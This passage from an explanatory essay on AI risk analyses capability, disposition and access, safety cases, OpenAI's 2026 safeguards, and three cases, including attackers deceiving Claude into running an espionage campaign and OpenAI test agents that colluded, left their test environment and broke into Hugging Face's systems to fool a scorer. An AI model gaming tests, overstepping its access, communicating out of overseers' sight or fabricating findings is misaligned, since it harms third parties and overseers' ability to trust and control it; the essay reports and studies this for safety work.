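| Stronger model, if it also makes five times as many attempts | 500 | 200 | 100 |

### Why the factors don't stay separate

Multiplying the three factors gives exactly the right answer if the assessor measures reach among the runs in which the agent makes an attempt, and success among the attempts that can reach the account. The product can be wrong if separate teams measure the factors under different conditions.

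For example, the original agent might try a colleague's login only when it comes across one that works. All 100 attempts would then occur in runs where the account is within reach. The right figure for reach would be 100% instead of 10%, and the company should expect 5 events a year even with the weaker model.

Greater ability can also widen a system's reach. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that on 20 September 2026 a research model OpenAI was training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited access to the internet. A list of the access OpenAI had given the model wouldn't have included the internet. A less skilled model in the same environment might never have found the flaw, and its testers could have recorded a reach of zero.

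Ability also changes which dispositions show in behaviour. In the earlier example of two agents that weighed success and penalties the same way, only the more skilled one took the unauthorised route. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the persistence of a model trained for long tasks gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Employees who used the model saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access to it.

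More skilled agents don't always try to break rules more often. An agent that can finish a task properly has less reason to use someone else's login. An assessor therefore can't estimate a new model's attempt rate by adding a fixed amount to an older model's rate, and has to measure it again.

International relations researchers have the same difficulty. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, noted that models of friendliness and hostility between nations usually left out military capability, although common sense suggests that the two strongly influence each other. For instance, a country may become more hostile because its neighbour has bought missiles, and the neighbour may then buy more.

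The product is still a fair guide when something outside the model fixes each factor. If the bank enforces a spending limit that the agent can't change, a better agent won't have a higher limit. The product also works well for comparing small changes to one system. Halving the number of runs should halve the expected number of events, as long as the tasks stay the same. The product is least reliable for predicting what a new, more capable model will do.

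Even a correct expected number of events can mislead, because it doesn't show whether they will happen separately or together. Copies of a model share their faults, so many of them may fail at once. An average of 0.5 events a year could mean a 1% chance of 50 events in a year and a 99% chance of none. The chance of at least one event would then be 1%, instead of the 39% expected if events were independent, but the company would have to be able to survive 50 events in one year.

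### Arguments that a system is safe

Developers can use the same factors to build a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Several British industries use this method, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Cases* how it could apply to advanced AI. A developer would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment was below a limit such as 0.1%. *Safety Cases* recommends lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation, where regulators weigh five levels of probability against five levels of severity.

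Clymer and colleagues use a robber and a diamond to explain the main arguments that an AI system is safe. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, is in jail or doesn't steal. Similarly, an AI system is safe if it is unable to do the harm, its developer has contained it, or people can trust it. These arguments roughly match success, reach and attempts in the formula, respectively.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, one very small factor can be enough to meet the limit on risk. In the invented example, a limit of 0.1% would require reducing the expected events from 0.5 to 0.001. If only the chance of success changed, it would have to fall from 5% to 0.01%. Most developers will therefore have to combine several arguments.

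**The system is unable to cause the harm.** To support this claim, a red team, people who play the attackers, lists the ways a model or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. The team then designs safer tasks that a model would have to master first. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the harm is a system surviving and earning money on the internet, and the test is whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. The model has to fail even after testers have trained it on human demonstrations, and it should fail by a wide margin.

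This argument no longer holds once the model learns from use, somebody trains it further or better tools appear. Clymer and colleagues rate it as strong and practical but expect it to fail for highly capable systems. In March 2024 they wrote that tests strongly suggested current systems were unable to escape to an unmonitored server. After the attack on Hugging Face, no developer can simply assume this about its strongest models.

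**The developer has contained the system.** The developer assumes the worst about the model or its users and asks whether the restrictions would hold. The evidence is that the weights are secure and that a red team can't get past the actual restrictions. The argument no longer applies if somebody steals the weights or changes what the system is connected to.

It also expires when the system becomes better than the red team at finding ways around the restrictions. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that containment arguments treat the red team's best strategies as the upper limit of what the system could do, an assumption that is hard to defend once the system is about as capable as human experts. AI has already beaten elite debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so human testers' failure to talk their way past a guard would be weak evidence that a model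 couldn't.

**People can trust the system.** Only this argument can still work when a system has both the skill and the opportunity to cause harm. The developer has to show that the model behaves well in a wide variety of reliable tests and will continue to do so in use. Clymer and colleagues describe the main obstacles. The conditions of use may differ from those of the tests, and a very rare input that no test included may cause terrible behaviour. A model might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. They thought ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances.

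The evidence goes out of date with each new version of the model, and possibly sooner if its instructions or tasks change. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next, partly because more capable models recognise artificial tests more easily. OpenAI combines fixed tests with records of real work and with "auditor" agents that keep altering a task to provoke bad behaviour. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked them.

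OpenAI also compared tests with real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Still, models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use. These results support using tests to choose between models, but they are also a reason not to put a test's failure rate straight into the formula as the chance of an attempt.

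For systems too complex for people to judge, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, that a credible AI adviser vouches for them. In the story of the diamond, the head of a security firm says the diamond is safe. But somebody must first show that the adviser can be trusted, so the problem moves to another system.

They also want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to withdraw approval as soon as it doesn't. Companies have made some of this routine. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report when new connections increase risk or further training changes a model's abilities. Six months is a long time for evidence about a model that may get new tools every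 week, so the rule about new connections matters more than the regular review.

A safety case is inherently biased because its writer is looking for reasons to think the system safe. Leveson criticises such cases for leaving out important dangers that reviewers then fail to notice. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing the other side, so that regulators hear both, as a court would.

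### OpenAI's proposals for safety cases

OpenAI adopted the idea after its incidents in the summer of 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because AI systems develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

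Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Any incident would count against the managers in charge of the run in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

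Vetoes help only if a manager is willing to use one against colleagues who want the run to continue. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine four claims:

- Training didn't reward models for subversion, which means secretly working against their developers.
- Strong tests and red teams don't provoke subversion.
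- Models haven't attempted it while employees were using them.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Most of these claims support trust in the model, while the claim about monitors supports containment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

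### Comparing the levers

A safety case shows where a system is weak. The next decision is what to change, and each factor has its own lever.

| | Withholding an ability | Training the disposition | Limiting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Useful work that needs the same skill | Training and testing, and some refusals of legitimate requests | Slower work, and tasks the system can no longer do |
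| Who can apply it | The developer | The developer, and anyone able to train the model further | The developer, the operator and often the user |
| What happens when it fails | The model has the skill after all, and people may find out only when somebody uses it | The model misbehaves, perhaps rarely, and every copy may share the fault | The system reaches whatever lay behind the barrier, though the operator may still be able to disconnect it |

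*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the research institute GovAI, lists filtering training data among current safeguards. If a model never learns a dangerous subject, a thief who steals its weights doesn't get the skill without training the model further. Reserving the skill for approved customers, as OpenAI does with Astra, is weaker protection because the model could still use it without being asked.

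A developer could also limit general ability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how capable "superintelligence" may become relative to people. The company reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This restriction hurts a developer the most, because one that stops alone may fall behind. OpenAI says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose out. The proposal restricts nobody until other developers accept such standards.

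**Training the disposition.** OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its public Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. CNA lists the spec's five values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. To be faithful, the model should work out what people want and use judgement where that is unclear. It doesn't have to obey every instruction literally, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains. An invoice agent with this disposition, told to "clear this month's bills", would leave out bills for goods that never arrived.

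The new version also adds guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. But it loosens the principle that a model should control and report its side effects, which is now set at the user level. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override principles at this level. He regrets the change, though an AI model he consulted predicted that it would make no practical difference.

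Zvi also criticizes the new document for grouping misaligned goals with execution errors as failures that originate with the model. The old document separated them. Combining them makes it easier to choose the wrong repair. If the invoice agent pays the wrong firm because it prioritizes finishing quickly, the developer should retrain that disposition. If it pays the wrong firm because it misreads the invoice, the developer should improve its skill or give it an easier task.

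OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec and says it is exploring new ways to train them. The Model Spec is therefore good evidence of the disposition OpenAI wants, but a safety case needs evidence of a model's actual disposition.

**Limiting access** is the only measure that the company in the invoice example can apply without the developer's help. Removing a permission that nobody uses takes almost no effort. Isolating a very capable model while still letting it do research is much harder. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays at OpenAI.

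Access limits also help because people need time to react. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the work. IT之家 reports that by November the company had a "control room" that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But someone still has to notice the problem and give the order, and until then the damage depends largely on what the system can reach.

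### From training to release

OpenAI's division of its safeguards is close to the formula's. Infosecurity Magazine summarises the safeguards as monitoring that detects bad behaviour, alignment that makes it less likely and security that limits what a system can access or affect. Alignment lowers the chance of an attempt, monitoring lowers the chance of success if somebody intervenes in time, and security reduces reach.

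In November OpenAI explained how its reliance on these safeguards changes as a model moves towards release. During research, it relies mainly on keeping the model in isolated environments. It has concluded from the Hugging Face attack that isolation alone isn't enough, so it also monitors the work and uses several barriers instead of one. When employees begin to use the model, they may give it access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on live monitoring and on controls that block actions such as sending sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. After public release, it also has to protect against misuse by very large numbers of customers.

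This order makes sense. Early in training, a model's disposition is still changing and nobody has had time to test it, so there is little basis for trust. After release, customers pay for a system that can act on their files and accounts, so an isolated one would be of little use to them.

The weak point is the move from one stage to the next. The company then gives the model access to far more, but much of its evidence for trusting the model comes from environments where the model could reach very little. A developer can reduce this problem by widening access gradually and measuring behaviour again at each step. OpenAI's reviews between stages could serve this purpose if they can delay a release.

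### Which lever for which system

Most operators can't retrain a model, and few systems need all three restricted at once. The table shows which to restrict first. "High" and "low" refer to the skill that a particular harm requires, so one system may belong in different rows for fraud and for hacking. A system with a harmless disposition can still do damage through mistakes or because a user tells it to.

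| Capability | Disposition | Access | Lever that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Harmful | Wide | Limiting access at once, because retraining takes longer and the system can already do damage |
| High | Harmful | Narrow | Training the disposition before anyone widens access, because a skilled system may get past its limits |
| High | Harmless | Wide | Withholding the most dangerous abilities from users who don't need them, because misuse is the main danger |
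| High | Harmless | Narrow | Limiting access, and widening it only in steps with new tests at each one |
| Low | Harmful | Wide | Limiting access, because the system is unlikely to get round even simple restrictions |
| Low | Harmful | Narrow | Training the disposition before an upgrade adds the missing skill |
| Low | Harmless | Wide | Limiting access to actions that people can check or reverse, because mistakes are the main danger |
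| Low | Harmless | Narrow | None urgently, but a new assessment after any change to the model, its tools or its task |

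## Three real cases diagnosed

Choosing what to restrict is easier after something has gone wrong, because an investigator can compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Lawyers call this the "but for" test: a factor counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened but for that factor. For a program that controls something, the test fits into a procedure with four steps:

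1. State the harm.
2. Describe the system's capabilities, dispositions and access, and also its surroundings, meaning the people, instructions and safeguards around it.
3. Change one factor, keep the others fixed, and ask whether the harm would still have happened.
4. Name the comparison that best fits the answers, such as a motor, a controlled material or an employee.

In the third step, the answer depends on what the investigator changes the factor to. Suppose the invoice agent sends a fraudster 40,000 euros in a single payment. A limit of 10,000 euros per payment would have stopped it, but a limit of 50,000 euros would not have. The investigator should therefore choose an alternative that somebody could realistically have chosen at the time. The best evidence comes from a case in which only that factor was different, and without such a case the answer is an educated guess.

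### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the total killed to 346. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. A program called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres, and it wanted the aircraft to handle like older 737s.

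MCAS had almost no capability beyond turning the stabiliser under certain conditions. A slightly more capable program that could detect when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed would probably have saved both flights.

MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had a disposition only in the sense that a fragile glass has one. When its sensor showed too steep an angle, it turned the stabiliser, and it could do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. A different rule would probably have prevented the crashes, so the disposition passes the "but for" test. But Boeing's engineers had written the rule and could read it, whereas nobody can read the habits of a trained model.

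The evidence on access is unusually good because the same aircraft had flown to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor the day before the Lion Air crash. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on that flight, but the crew switched off the motor that turned the stabiliser and landed safely. MCAS and the false reading were the same the next day, but MCAS kept control of the motor. Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could turn the stabiliser at a time, from 0.6 degrees in an early design to 2.5 degrees in the final one.

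Pilots had to disconnect the motor early, though. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Conditions outside the software made a timely response less likely. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew didn't know what was pushing the plane's nose down. The company also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the fault within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator.

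The hazard therefore lay in the actuator and the design around it. Ng's electric motor is the best comparison, because the same rule connected to a warning lamp would have hurt nobody. But the case counts against the view that regulating finished products is enough. Few products face stricter approval than passenger aircraft, yet the US regulator approved this one after delegating much of the checking to Boeing.

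### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In the second case, people who meant to do harm used a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hacking by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and announced it on 13 November.

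According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. The hackers falsely presented the work to Anthropic's model Claude as defensive testing for a security firm, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation independently. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few important decisions.

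If those percentages are right and the people's share of the work can't shrink further, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. But the percentages are Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders can't check them. Security researchers complained that the company hadn't published the technical traces that would let other firms look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, told the news site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Anthropic first announced thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. It also reported that Claude had sometimes exaggerated or made up findings, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

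These doubts are much more about how much the model contributed than about the diagnosis. The counterfactual test has a clear result for the hackers. Without them, Claude wouldn't have attacked anybody, since nothing in the account suggests that it chose a target unasked. With a much weaker model, the hackers would have had to do more of the work themselves. Governments broke into one another's networks long before language models existed, so the hackers might still have attacked some of the 30 organisations, but probably fewer of them or more slowly.

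Claude's disposition mattered, even though it didn't supply the purpose. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such work, so the hackers had to deceive it. A more suspicious model might have stopped them, but it would also have turned away honest testers who asked for the same things. Removing one tool would have achieved little, because the hackers connected the tools themselves and could add another. Anthropic did control the accounts they used to access Claude, and it closed them.

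The dual-use comparison mostly fits. People decided what to use Claude's skill for, and the supplier's best remedy was to choose its customers more carefully. But Claude, unlike enriched uranium, could refuse to be used, so those people falsely told it that the work was defensive testing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents tried to do better on the test by leaving the test environment and entering the systems of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. They obtained limited internal data and copied four private collections of the company's code. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, and explained that it had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests so that the test would show their full ability.

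Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

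The test made this more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI's technical report found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Many agents had already found the final answer by cheating, but they believed a scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer reached in the wrong way. They looked for a way to fool the scorer and hoped that Hugging Face's systems held clues.

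They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so these agents could have received full marks without attacking anybody.

The table applies the counterfactual test.

| Factor changed | Evidence | Would the break-in have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a much weaker model | No rerun, but the attack depended on software flaws that nobody had reported | Almost certainly not |
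| Disposition: a model that stops when a task looks impossible | A few agents refused to take part, while most carried on | Probably not, if nearly every copy stopped |
| Access: no connection to anything outside the test | None needed, because there would have been no route out | No |
| Surroundings: only solvable tasks | The agents' discussions were overwhelmingly about unsolved tasks | Probably not in this form |
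| Surroundings: the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers | Later experiments by OpenAI | Probably not |

The experiments in the last row most resemble the safe flight to Jakarta. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software customers get. OpenAI also ran its current monitoring system on records of the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

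Both results are OpenAI's own, and the technical report calls the first one preliminary. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring for a group than for a single agent, because as a crude estimate it would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent that finds a way in can tell the others. Alerts help only if somebody acts on them, and on 27 June, when a security tool had flagged unusual activity that OpenAI's staff traced to agents in the same kind of test, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

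Capability is also harder to assess here than in the other cases. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time. A capability test that succeeded in isolating each agent would therefore have underestimated what 1,200 of them could do together.

The agents don't compare well to things without goals. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, so it wasn't a case of dual use, and all four assumptions behind the tool analogy failed. The agents behaved most like employees who break the law to meet their employer's target. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* shows how poorly the usual categories fit. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he strongly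 believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### Rival readings of the break-in

OpenAI traces the incident to four kinds of misaligned behaviour by the agents: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. It also says it had left its usual safeguards off. Wijk and colleagues focus more on what the agents were trying to achieve, and report that many helped other agents even though this somewhat hindered their own tasks.

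Several commentators think that talk of "rogue" AI misdescribes what happened. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a Noema essay by Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026), argues that a truly general intelligence would question a plan that events had shown to be absurd. It describes language models as "plot extenders" that continue whatever story their instructions begin. An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues, under the heading "Capabilities, Not Consciousness", that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment then made matters worse.

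In *AI risks are real, but they're not what you think*, Kaimar Karu, a former Estonian technology minister, writes about agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in general, without naming Hugging Face. He sees these agents as automated applications that people gave insufficiently detailed instructions and limits. He points out that if a hammer falls off scaffolding and hits someone, somebody put it there carelessly.

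| Reading | Main cause | Were the agents acting on goals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour, partly learned in training, with safeguards off | Yes, in ways "that no human directed" |
| Wijk and colleagues | Impossible tasks and a shared effort to fool the scorer | Yes, including the goals of other agents |
| Archer and Suhendra | Models' inability to question a plan | Only in the sense of extending a plan they were given |
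| Breakthrough Journal | Tactics that training rewarded, used in a badly secured test | Little evidence that they acted of their own volition |
| Karu, on agents in general | Poor instructions, limits and monitoring | No, they carry out commands |

The dispute over motive is factual, because a record of the agents' behaviour could settle it. In July, OpenAI explained the break-in as an attempt to obtain test solutions, and in August it still called the search for solutions a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had AI systems classify 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%.

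This favours Wijk and colleagues, but not decisively. They didn't have time to check the classifications, many agents had both motives, and the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The motive also affects which fix would work. Keeping solutions offline would give an agent that wants them less reason to break in, while an agent that fears an imaginary scorer needs accurate information about how the test works, or credit for reporting that a task can't be done.

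Wijk and colleagues found agents that described the attack as outside their task, and none that decided it was allowed. These records contradict Fortune's July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" (Fortune, 2026). One agent reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack, and continued. In the cases the investigators examined, ethical concerns rarely changed what an agent did. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and only a handful considered it.

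The records only partly support Karu's explanation. The instructions made clear which method the agents should use, and the agents worked hard to get around that rule. But better instructions and other controls seem to have helped enormously in OpenAI's later experiments. Karu himself notes that such applications may not comply with every rule people give them, which is very close to saying that they have dispositions.

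Breakthrough Journal and OpenAI's technical report agree that successful cheating earned rewards during training and that more serious forms of it became more common. Despite the heading about capabilities, this explains how the models acquired a disposition. The essay also claims that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and compares incidents like this one to test flights that push a prototype to its limits. The Hugging Face case doesn't refute the claim, since the safeguards were off. But test flights normally take place away from other people's property, and this incident harmed a company that had no part in the test.

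Most of the remaining disagreement is about words. OpenAI writes that no human directed the dangerous actions, while Karu insists that applications carry out the commands they receive. Both descriptions can be true, because people assigned the hacking tasks but nobody told the agents to enter Hugging Face. The agents had goals if a "goal" is any outcome that a system keeps steering towards, but the records give little reason to think they had goals if the word requires consciousness or a purpose that nobody else supplied. Further study of the messages would not settle which definition to use.

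Archer and Suhendra's argument mixes the two kinds of dispute. Some agents judged the attack unethical and left, and others vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to data because they considered it manipulative. This is surprising if models can't question a plan. Archer and Suhendra could answer that these agents were only continuing another familiar story, one in which somebody refuses. That may be so, but then no behaviour could count against their claim, which becomes a claim about what "questioning" means. Their description does fit the majority of agents, who noticed the problem and went on anyway.

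The choice of words still matters for responsibility. An employer can be answerable for a driver who decided to speed, so blaming an agent needn't distract from the people who launched it, as Karu worries it does. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot. Someone could agree and still hold OpenAI wholly responsible for the attack.

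### When every factor was necessary

In the Hugging Face case, the test gives much the same answer for every factor. A much weaker model, a sealed environment or a model that gave up would each probably have prevented the break-in. The test therefore can't show how much of the harm each factor caused. If a harm requires four factors and removing any one of them prevents it, each accounts for all of the harm, and the four shares add up to 400%, so it makes no sense to say that 40% of the hazard lay in the agents' disposition.

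People usually deal with this by picking out whatever was unusual. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré discuss why we say that a dropped match caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen. The fire needed both, but oxygen is normally there. By this standard, the agents' behaviour stands out in the Hugging Face case, because a strong hacking model and switched-off filters were ordinary parts of such a test. But what counts as normal can change quickly. Once developers expect skilled agents to try to get out, a weakly sealed environment will look like the unusual factor, and therefore the cause.

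The test can also fail in the opposite direction. At one stage of the incident, two agents independently gained the same deeper access to the computer running their test, so removing either one would have made little difference. The same is true of most of the 700 attackers, so an investigator who tested them one at a time could find that hardly any mattered. The investigator has to change the model the attackers shared, or the whole group at once.

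The test also doesn't identify the best repair, which depends on what each change costs, who can make it and whether it would prevent other accidents too. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle became too steep, and never push the nose down harder than the pilots could pull it up. Regulators also required new training for pilots. Nobody had to work out which fault had contributed most to the 346 deaths before making these changes.
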